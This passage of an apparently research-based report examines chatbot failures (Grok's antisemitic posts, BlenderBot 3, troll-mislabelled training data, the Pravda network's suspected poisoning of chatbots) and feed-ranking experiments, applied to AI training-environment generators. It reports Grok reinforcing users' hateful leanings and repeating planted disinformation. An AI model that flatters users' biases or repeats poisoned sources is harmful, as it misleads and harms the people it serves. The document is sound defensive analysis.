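According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to set aside its usual values to engage the user. They also made it reinforce any leanings the user had already brought out, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

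On this account, Grok behaved much like the learner in the simulated hateful forum. But xAI could delete a few lines of text within a day, whereas a behavior rewarded in training is stored in the network itself and would take further training to remove.

The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records. According to Samaa TV, his reason was that Grok had started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges, with no earlier bigoted post in the thread. This is a strong objection to Musk's remark that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", because there was no bigoted prompt to comply with. It is a weaker objection to xAI's longer explanation, because an instruction to be engaging and unafraid of giving offence could produce an insult in a civil thread.

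There was also a fourth instruction, which xAI did not blame. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to an update from the previous weekend that told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed this line on Tuesday, 8 July. The dates help to check the two explanations, because antisemitic posts from before 11 p.m. on Monday could not have resulted from the later update.

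xAI evidently did not consider the weekend line dangerous in itself. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised instructions included it again, now with a demand for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

The sudden change suggests that some instruction triggered it. But none of the lines xAI quoted mentions Jews or Hitler, so Grok must have got the antisemitic ideas from its training or from posts it read. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* quotes an outside researcher who thought looser moderation on X might have made Grok's pretraining data more hateful over time, but could not tell without seeing the data. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that training, instructions and the material Grok gathers all probably contributed. A useful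 test would be to give other companies' models the same instructions and threads. If those models stayed civil, Grok's training would have to be part of the explanation.

A related fault soon appeared in a newer version, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, which it did not have, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, a joke about Grok's earlier failure. Grok had used the web as ground truth for a question about itself. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of this and the main change to the instructions, which told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions. An environment generator that keeps collecting new pages could likewise find its earlier learners' mistakes and turn them into tasks.

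The revised instructions also told Grok to answer controversial questions by searching for sources that represent all parties. This may work for a dispute about tax policy, but when the question is whether measles vaccines cause autism, Grok could treat a conspiracy forum and a medical agency as two parties to a debate.

### BlenderBot 3

For Tay and Grok, there are striking examples but no count of how often they went wrong. BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022, is much better documented. It was a 175-billion-parameter model that could search the internet and store information from earlier conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from its first three and a half months.

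They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. Three paid crowdworkers then judged each message in a sample of about 13,000, and their majority vote decided the result.

| | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Users' messages: good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Users' messages: inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
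| BlenderBot's replies: good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| BlenderBot's replies: inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

BlenderBot was about four times as likely to give an inappropriate reply in an adversarial conversation as in a standard one, but it still wrote inappropriate messages much less often than the people provoking it. It wrote about 1.96 million replies in standard conversations and 0.8 million in adversarial ones. At the rates in the table, roughly 11,600 and 19,200 of these were inappropriate. Adversarial conversations therefore accounted for less than 30% of all replies but about 60% of the inappropriate ones.

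The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A bad reply could itself help put a conversation in the adversarial group, which would exaggerate the difference. The rates are also for a chatbot whose safety classifier replaced replies it judged unsafe, so the raw model would probably have done worse.

Users' behaviour also depended on publicity. Xu and colleagues saw far fewer adversarial conversations during a small trial before the official release. After the press coverage, many people wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta and its chief executive. A developer who measures the quality of conversations during an unpublicised trial could badly misjudge the conversations the same system will collect once it is well known.

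### Learning from BlenderBot's users

Meta wanted to use the conversations to improve the chatbot, so it had to decide what counted as a good reply. Users could press thumbs up or thumbs down, but their judgements were unreliable. Crowdworkers approved of 89.7% of the replies that users had liked, but also 45.8% of the replies that users had marked inappropriate.

Xu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict whether a crowdworker would call a message good. A version trained only on users' reactions agreed with the crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. Training on 22,928 crowdworker labels instead raised this to 88.8%, even though those labels covered less than 0.5% of the messages in the collection.

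The team then compared ways of using the conversations to train a smaller, three-billion-parameter chatbot. Each score below is the share of the chatbot's replies that the reward model classified as good.

| Material added to training | Good replies |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| Users' messages, as examples to imitate | 79.0% |
| All of BlenderBot's replies, as examples to imitate | 84.2% |
| Replies with users' thumbs up or down | 85.1% |
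| Replies labelled by the reward model | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% |

In the last three rows, the chatbot learned to imitate good replies and avoid bad ones. Training made each word of a bad reply less likely compared with an alternative the model might have written.

The method in the second row comes closest to using human conversation as ground truth, and it made the chatbot worse. The conversations became useful once something other than the users' behaviour determined which parts to copy. The size of the gain is less certain, because the reward model both labelled the training examples and graded the result. An independent measure, the overlap with replies that members of the laboratory had approved, rose only from 16.5 to 17.5 after one round of training with the reward model's labels.

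Training the small chatbot with the reward model's labels improved its replies on average but did not make them safer. Xu and colleagues tested the chatbot on the most hostile conversations and used a classifier to check its answers. The original version answered safely 64.2% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the version trained with the labels. They suggest that the reward model took account of many qualities besides safety and approved some unsafe replies. If an environment generator combines safety and helpfulness in a single score, developers who watch only the total could miss a similar decline in safety.

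Teaching the chatbot what to say instead worked much better. The team added examples in which the chatbot answered abuse with a fixed sentence that changed the subject, and it then gave safe answers 99.4% of the time in the most hostile conversations. But it also used the sentence in harmless conversations, and its general score fell to 39.7%. The team then varied the sentence's wording, made it mention the subject under discussion, and added examples that discouraged changing the subject when nothing was wrong. The general score recovered to 90.4%, and 99.6% of answers in the most hostile conversations were judged safe. Many of those safe answers were presumably deflections, which are better than abuse but don't help someone who needs an answer.

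The team trained the full-sized chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, in three rounds with the reward model and the updated safety classifier. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its responses good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and 0.4% inappropriate, down from 1.3%. This test used 213 conversations in which the preceding messages were safe, so it doesn't measure how BlenderBot 3x would respond to trolls.

Members of the public also seemed to prefer the new version. Over 957 conversations, they liked 3.47% of its replies and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the old one, but they marked slightly more of its replies as nonsensical. Few people press the like or dislike button, so these percentages are less informative than the crowdworkers' ratings.

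### Judging the user instead of the message

Xu and colleagues prepared the data for BlenderBot 3x by discarding approved examples from users who had written something unsafe during their conversations. This follows *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), in which Ju, Xu and colleagues studied how a system can learn from the public when some people deliberately mislead it.

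They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages from 200 examples, about ten from each simulated user. Half the users were helpers, who labelled every message correctly. The rest were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test. To find suspicious labels, they trained a model on part of the data and checked whether its predictions matched the labels in the rest.

The table shows the finished classifier's error rate for these ordinary trolls and for "gaslight" trolls, who submit only disguised abuse and label all of it safe.

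| Treatment of the training data | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users entirely | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, and suspicious messages from everyone else | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, using the true answers | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, considering both the user and the message worked best. If a user disagrees with the model once, the model may be wrong, but a user who disagrees with it eight times in ten is probably a troll. Removing users entirely was less effective because even a troll who lies 80% of the time gives two correct labels in ten, and with only 200 examples the classifier needed them.

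A more gradual version of the method gives each message a score,

score = αf + (1 − α)g,

where f is the probability the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets how much the individual message counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and two users each submit a message for which f is 0.4. If the first user's other messages average 0.9, the score is 0.65. If the second user's average 0.3, the score is 0.35. A program that removes anything below 0.5 keeps the first message and drops the second, although they look equally doubtful on their own. (The numbers are invented.) This version had an error rate of 15% with ordinary trolls.

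It also worked on real conversations. Crowdworkers labelled 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, and Ju and colleagues found that a user's other messages helped identify the troll-like ones.

None of the methods improved on unfiltered training against gaslight trolls, and most did worse. Filtering single messages caught only 12% of the trolls' messages, and 71% of what it removed came from honest users. The model had no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse, so it mostly learned the trolls' labels. Removing whole users caught 63% of the trolls' messages and removed none from honest users, yet it led to the highest error rate, which is difficult to explain. The polite essay about racial inferiority that word filters miss would cause the same problem if its readers kept rating it as harmless.

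These methods measure agreement with the rest of the data, so where most of the data is wrong, they misclassify honest users as trolls. The exploration criterion's consistency condition has the same weakness.

A generator could apply the same idea to websites, trusting a page less if other pages on the site were unreliable. A troll could get around this kind of check by opening a new account for every message, and a propagandist could do so by creating new websites.

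### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect that their real purpose is to influence AI systems, which would be a form of data poisoning. Two audits in 2025 reached very different conclusions about whether the sites were succeeding in influencing AI systems.

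NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, published the first in March. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it, and 18% did neither. In 56 answers, the chatbot linked to false stories on the network's sites.

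In the later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues sent 13 questions from Manchester and Bern to four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites. In most of the answers that did so, the chatbot warned that the claim was unverified or disputed. The references tended to appear when a question concerned a narrow claim that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids and consider them a better explanation for the references than successful manipulation.

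Much of the difference may come from the questions. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the falsehood or asked for help spreading it, so its overall rate does not measure how often an ordinary question would produce a falsehood. The prompts are still a reasonable test of what a propagandist could get a chatbot to write. The second study is closer to ordinary use, but it was small and used different claims and fewer chatbots. The two percentages therefore can't show whether chatbots improved during the year.

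Neither audit examined the chatbots' training data. A false answer with a link probably came from a live search, while one without a link could have come from search or from training. Manipulation and data voids can both contribute to the same false answer, because a planted page is most likely to be the top result when nobody else has written about the subject. Similarly, 250 documents were enough to teach a model an association that no other document contradicted.

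An environment generator that searched for an obscure rumour might find only the network's version, repeated on dozens of sites that look like independent sources. Blocking the known sites would help until the network opened new ones. A more durable precaution would be to write an answer key for a claim only if at least one reliable source, independent of the network, has addressed it.

### What the cases can establish

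Companies usually know the most about why their chatbots failed, but they have an interest in giving the least embarrassing explanation. Microsoft emphasised the attackers, and xAI a coding error. Both explanations may be largely true, but they draw attention away from how the companies had chosen and trained their models. Xu and colleagues also worked for Meta, whose chatbot they studied, though Meta released conversations and ratings that other researchers can examine.

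The best-known examples are also unrepresentative. The blogger who investigated Tay noticed that press articles used screenshots from trolls, which could leave out the user's request that Tay "repeat after me". Nobody has published the share of Tay's 96,000 tweets that were hateful.

Case reports can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened, but they can't show how common it is among all chatbots that learn from or search the web, because uneventful releases get little attention. New America does mention Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, as a success, and suggests that tighter restrictions on speech in China may have helped.

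None of these chatbots trained in automatically generated environments. The cases are most relevant to generators that use live websites or conversations with users, two of the four routes by which web material can enter an environment.

| Case | Route of entry | Cause | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users | Copying on request, and possibly learning | Tweets, forum posts and Microsoft's account | Shutdown, then a successor that avoided contentious topics |
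| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Private messages | Training on private conversations | Oh's case study | Suspension, a fine and an ethics checklist |
| Grok, July 2025 | Posts on X | Instructions to match the tone of posts, probably with some influence from training | xAI's ablations and outsiders' observations | Removal of the instructions |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Live web search | A search that found a meme about Grok | xAI's account | New instructions |
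| BlenderBot 3, 2022–23 | Users | Provocation and imperfect safety filtering | Crowdworkers' ratings of a sample from 227,637 conversations | Checked labels, retraining and practice in safe replies |
| Pravda network, 2025 | Live web search, possibly training data | Disputed: deliberate manipulation or gaps in reliable coverage | Two audits with different questions | Blocking known sites and requiring independent sources |

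## Experiments and audits on recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each person sees, are easier to study than the failures of public chatbots. Researchers have given randomly chosen users different feeds and compared what happened. The results are relevant to environment generators because these generators also use past responses to choose what to present next.

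### How a recommender learns

A recommender predicts how a particular user would respond to each post in a pool and scores the posts from these predictions. It shows the user the highest-scoring posts and trains on the responses. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response, including retweeting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. Ranking posts by such predictions is called engagement ranking.

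A platform has to combine the predictions into one score, usually by giving each a weight. Suppose a reply is worth 10 points and a like 1 point (the numbers are invented). A post with a 5% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.6. A post with a 1% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like scores 0.5, so it ranks lower. The first post would still rank higher if every reply to it were angry, because the score counts all replies equally.

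### The feedback loop

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled what happens when the user changes as well as the system. (Ray Jiang, the first author, is not the Minqi Jiang who proposed the exploration criterion.) In their simulations, the number μₜ(a) stands for a user's interest in item a at step t, and the chance of a click is

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μₜ(a))).

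An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance. The response then changes the interest:

μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) + δ(a) if the user clicks, and μₜ(a) − δ(a) if the user sees the item but does not click.

Interest in anything the user does not see stays the same. An item can be a single post or a whole category.

For example, a user might start with an interest of 0.2 in hostile political posts and 0.1 in local news. The system predicts clicks perfectly and shows one category per round, δ is 0.5 for both, and the user happens to click every time. (These numbers are invented, and δ is far larger than in the paper so that three rounds are enough to show the effect.)

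| Round | Interest in hostile posts | Chance of a click on hostile posts | Chance of a click on local news | Category shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 55% | 52% | Hostile posts |
| 2 | 0.7 | 67% | 52% | Hostile posts |
| 3 | 1.2 | 77% | 52% | Hostile posts |

After the third click, the interest is 1.7 and the chance of another click is 85%. A difference of about two percentage points has grown to more than 30, and the system has never shown local news. But the chance of three clicks in a row was only 28%. If the user had ignored the first hostile post, the interest in hostile posts would have fallen to −0.3 and the system would have shown local news next.

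Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues call a user's interests *weakly degenerate* if they keep straying arbitrarily far from where they began, even if they sometimes return. They are *strongly degenerate* if they move away without limit and never come back. Weak degeneracy is not very alarming, since a number that rises or falls by one with each toss of a fair coin also meets the definition. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people fear, and it occurs if each change in interests is limited in size and extreme interests tend to become more extreme.

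The team simulated five ways of choosing items over 5,000 steps, showing five items at each step. Every method except random choice quickly narrowed the feed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest, and better prediction narrowed it sooner. Trying items at random can slow this narrowing, but it can also speed it up by revealing which items are most habit-forming. The most reliable remedy was to keep adding new items and limit how often the user sees each one.

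The simulation used no data from real people, and critics and defenders of social media disagree about its central assumption, that a click increases interest. People also get bored, and in the simulation a click lowered the user's interest in about half the items, those with a negative δ. The paper states that interest in every item runs to an extreme, but under its update rule, interest in these items tends to drift back towards zero.

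The model is still useful because it separates two effects that people often confuse in public debate. In the paper's terms, a *filter bubble* is a narrow selection by the system, while an *echo chamber* is a change in the user caused by repeated exposure. An audit of a feed can detect a filter bubble, but detecting an echo chamber requires measuring the people who read the feed.

### What Twitter's algorithm selected

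Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The second list reflects each user's choice of accounts, so differences between the lists show what the algorithm added to that choice.

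The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 would mean that the average tweet from the algorithm had a higher rating than about 59% of those in the chronological list.

| Rating | Algorithm compared with chronological list |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
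| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The algorithm selected angrier political tweets than users would have seen from their choice of accounts alone, and users said they wanted those tweets less. This is good evidence that engagement measures something other than what people say they want. Labels from GPT-4 gave similar results, so the finding does not depend only on how partisan readers interpreted their opponents' tweets.

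The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit also measured people's feelings immediately after they read each tweet, and those feelings may fade within minutes. On the other hand, the comparison with the chronological list may understate the algorithm's influence, because Twitter had probably suggested some of the accounts that people followed, and the people who ran those accounts may have learned to write in the style that the algorithm promoted.

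### YouTube and users' own choices

Many early critics claimed that YouTube's recommendations gradually led people from ordinary videos to extreme ones, the so-called "rabbit hole". Milli and colleagues summarise later studies that found viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other websites. Those viewers may already have been looking for such material. A list of the videos they watched would look the same whether the algorithm had led them there or they had found the videos themselves.

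The later studies weaken the claim that recommendations are the main route to extreme videos, but the algorithm can also influence which channels people subscribe to. Someone may have subscribed to a channel because YouTube recommended it a year ago, yet a study of this week's clicks would count their visit as their own choice. An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) has since shown that a feed algorithm can change which accounts people follow.

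### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Meta worked with academics on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 United States election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed for three months and compared them with people who kept the usual algorithm. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. Their political knowledge, their views on issues and their hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

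The finding on incivility agrees with the Twitter audit, where the algorithm also showed more hostile material than a chronological feed did. But here the algorithm seemed to protect users from untrustworthy sources.

However, Meta changed the algorithm during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, some to slow rumours of voter fraud. In the original study, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data on views of news articles, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of Facebook views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% after the election.

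The algorithmic feed had about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in a chronological feed of the same size. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The algorithmic feed would then still have had less untrustworthy material than the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%. This correction is rough. It may be too large, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election, or too small, if rumours would have surged without the measures.

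Two related experiments more directly changed what people saw. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The users saw less uncivil language, but their political attitudes did not change on any of eight measures, including belief in false claims. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70%. This too had no measurable effect, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it.

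Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also found that the average user saw little from these sources, because a small group accounted for much of the exposure. An average can hide a similar concentration in a generator's output. If 0.5% of tasks contain a false claim, most sets of tasks will have few or no false claims, but a set about vaccines may have many.

Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* reports that Meta has cited this series of studies as proof that its platforms influence politics and polarisation less than many people assume. The results support only a narrower conclusion, that particular changes made for a few months to the feeds of adults who had mostly used the platforms for years had little effect on their attitudes. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher warns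 that technology companies may use the newest study to exonerate themselves.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An algorithmic feed may continue to influence people after they leave it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this without X's cooperation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had used the algorithm before the experiment and some had not, so the team could separately measure the effects of switching it on and off.

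The effects below are again in standard deviations. None of those in the last column is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
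| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. A small sample can't easily explain the second result, because about 3,760 people took part in that comparison and only about 1,200 in the first. The algorithm did not make users more hostile to the other party, so the experiment is stronger evidence of persuasion than of polarisation.

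The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% against 14.6%) and far fewer posts from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). People who switched it on also began following more conservative activists. If they had then returned to a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been nine percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off would therefore have left much of its influence in place.

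This may explain why the Meta experiment, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. Gauthier and colleagues add that people who left Facebook altogether in a 2018 experiment did become less polarised. But the two groups in their own study differed from the start, because the chronological feed was not X's default and only 24% of participants had chosen it. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not change the result, but people who seek out a chronological feed may differ in ways that no survey recorded.

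### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed only the position of hostile political posts instead of replacing the entire algorithm, which changes many things at once. A language model checked each political post on X for eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

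The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the feed was altered for the last seven. For some of the 1,256 participants, a browser extension pushed hostile posts so far down the feed that they saw 91% fewer. Others saw 23% more, and each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be very small.

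A 23% increase in posts had about as much effect as a 91% reduction, so each extra post seems to have had a much larger effect than each hidden one, though the margins of error are wide. The extra posts agreed with the reader's own politics, while some of the posts the extension hid did not, so the difference may arise because people are more easily persuaded by contempt from their own side.

The altered feeds also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, by about four or five points out of 100, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. Likes, reposts and time spent on X did not change significantly. Among political posts, the hostile ones did not attract more engagement than moderate ones, which complicates the usual explanation that platforms promote hostility because it keeps people engaged. Political posts of all kinds attracted more engagement than other posts,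 so an algorithm could spread hostility simply by favouring political posts.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. The Twitter audit found hostile posts and brief reactions to them, while the Meta experiments tested for changes in attitudes that usually form over decades. A feed can therefore contain much more anger without changing how its readers view other people three months later.

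The results also depend on the comparison feed. A chronological feed removes the algorithm's choices but keeps every angry account the user follows. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes may have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts and left most other material alone, so an effect would have been easier to detect. They also chose people whose feeds already contained a fair amount of politics.

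The studies also differ in platform and date, and each result describes only one version of one company's algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues studied X in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought it, and a different owner might have promoted different posts. Meta's emergency measures of 2020 show that a platform's algorithm can change even partway through a study.

Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on the whole network. If one person in a thousand receives a chronological feed, politicians and newspapers have no reason to write differently, and the person's friends keep sharing what the algorithm shows them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) used a simulation fitted to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022 to estimate what would happen if everyone switched.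 In the simulation, a chronological feed for all users spread attention over more accounts and reduced the separation between audiences in every month. Teaching people to recognise manipulation, or reminding them to think about accuracy, left that separation almost unchanged.

The simulation tracked the real separation between audiences only moderately well (a correlation of 0.61). Users in it could retweet only accounts they had retweeted the month before, and politicians could not change what they posted. Because the simulation measured attention rather than attitudes, it does not contradict the Meta experiments. It shows that a debate could become less divided in structure while surveys of its participants found no change.

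### Ranking by something other than engagement

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. From the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated, they selected the ten that participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. When the team broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one, these attacks became much rarer, and participants did not see more material from their own side.

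Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies already use stated preferences from surveys in ranking, and that doing so can help to keep users. This is difficult in practice because platforms record clicks constantly but survey answers rarely. Companies that earn money from advertising also have a reason to prefer whatever keeps people scrolling, and in Twitter's internal tests, engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the platform.

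Another approach, called bridging-based ranking, promotes posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center argues that platforms should make it the default because engagement ranking is divisive and chronological feeds reward whoever posts most.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the platforms' own feed rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension that reordered, removed or added posts. One version promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another did the same while demoting insults and outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth used posts that a language model predicted both parties would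 value, and the fifth added articles from 95 credible news sources.

Taken together, the five versions narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees out of 100. Stray and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to about two and a half years of the recent rise in polarisation. Individually, only the version that also demoted outrage and the version that added news had statistically significant effects. The estimated effect of the version based on approval from both parties was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

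These results are modest. The team tested ten main outcomes and found significant changes in three. If no feed had any effect and the outcomes were independent, ten tests would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time, so on its own, the polarisation result would be weak evidence. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes it more credible. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the same changes across a whole platform could have a larger effect.

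The changes had little effect on how much time participants spent on the platforms. They spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so a less divisive feed need not be less popular. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes. The added news did not measurably improve their knowledge of current events.

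### What carries over to environment generators

The loop itself also occurs in automatically generated learning environments, with tasks in place of posts and a learner in place of the user. Like the exploration criterion, an engagement score has no term for truth or harm.

A recommender's score for hostile posts rises as the user clicks on them, but a task's learning potential falls as the learner masters it. The next table uses invented numbers to repeat the three rounds for a generator that must choose between copying a hateful forum and writing a moderation exercise. It uses p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate, as a simple stand-in for learning potential.

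| Round | Success on the hateful forum | Score of the hateful forum | Score of the moderation exercise | Task chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.21 | Hateful forum |
| 2 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.21 | Hateful forum |
| 3 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.21 | Moderation exercise |

The recommender in the earlier example was still showing hostile posts in the third round, whereas the generator has switched to another task. This makes endless repetition of one hateful task less likely, but it does not prevent the harm, because the score fell only after the learner had become good at pleasing the forum. The generator might also write a second forum with different insults, where the learner would have more to learn. Constantly adding new items, the remedy proposed by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, would not help if all the new items were in the same hateful category.

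Some tasks could also keep a high score without teaching anything. For example, a forum might be split evenly between two hostile camps, so that every reply pleases one and angers the other, and the camp that votes first might be picked at random. The learner would succeed half the time whatever it wrote, so p(1 − p) would stay at its maximum of 0.25. A generator using this score would keep choosing the forum, much as an engagement algorithm might. A score based on measured improvement would drop to zero, so developers should prefer one if they can run the extra tests.

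The findings about human attitudes carry over poorly to automatically generated learning environments. An adult who reads a false post on Facebook already has opinions, hears from other people and gains nothing by agreeing with the post, whereas a learner in a badly designed environment earns a reward for giving the false answer. The lack of attitude changes in the Meta experiments therefore offers little reassurance to a developer whose answer keys contain errors. It is slightly more relevant to tasks where a false claim appears on a page but does not affect the reward.

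The evidence from recommenders applies almost directly to a generator like the virtual assistant that Jiang and colleagues imagine in their work on the exploration criterion. That assistant learns from its own conversations and counts engagement as success, so it would have the same incentive as Twitter's algorithm to promote provocative material, and it could also write that material itself. Asking users whether they valued a reply would probably make the replies less angry, but judging by the Twitter audit, users might still approve of attacks on their opponents.

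The experiment on X also suggests that hateful tasks may have harmed a learner even if removing them brings no improvement, because the habits it learned from them could persist. A developer could run a fairer test by starting with identical learners that have never encountered such tasks, then training one group on tasks chosen for learning progress, another on tasks chosen for the engagement of simulated users and a third on tasks chosen at random from the same seeds. Like the chronological feed, the random tasks would show how much hostility was already in the material before any score was used to select from it.

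The reward could also be based on approval across groups instead of approval by the majority. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of a simulated forum's members belong to one camp. A reply with a slur pleases 90% of that camp and 10% of the other, while a civil reply pleases 60% and 50%. The slur has higher overall approval, at 74% to 58%. If the reward is the lower of the two camps' approval rates, the civil reply scores 50% and the slur 10%. This rule depends on having the right camps in the simulation, since a slur against a group with no members there could please both. It also does nothing about falsehoods that both camps believe. For example, Democrats and Republicans might equally approve of advice to take antibiotics for a cold.
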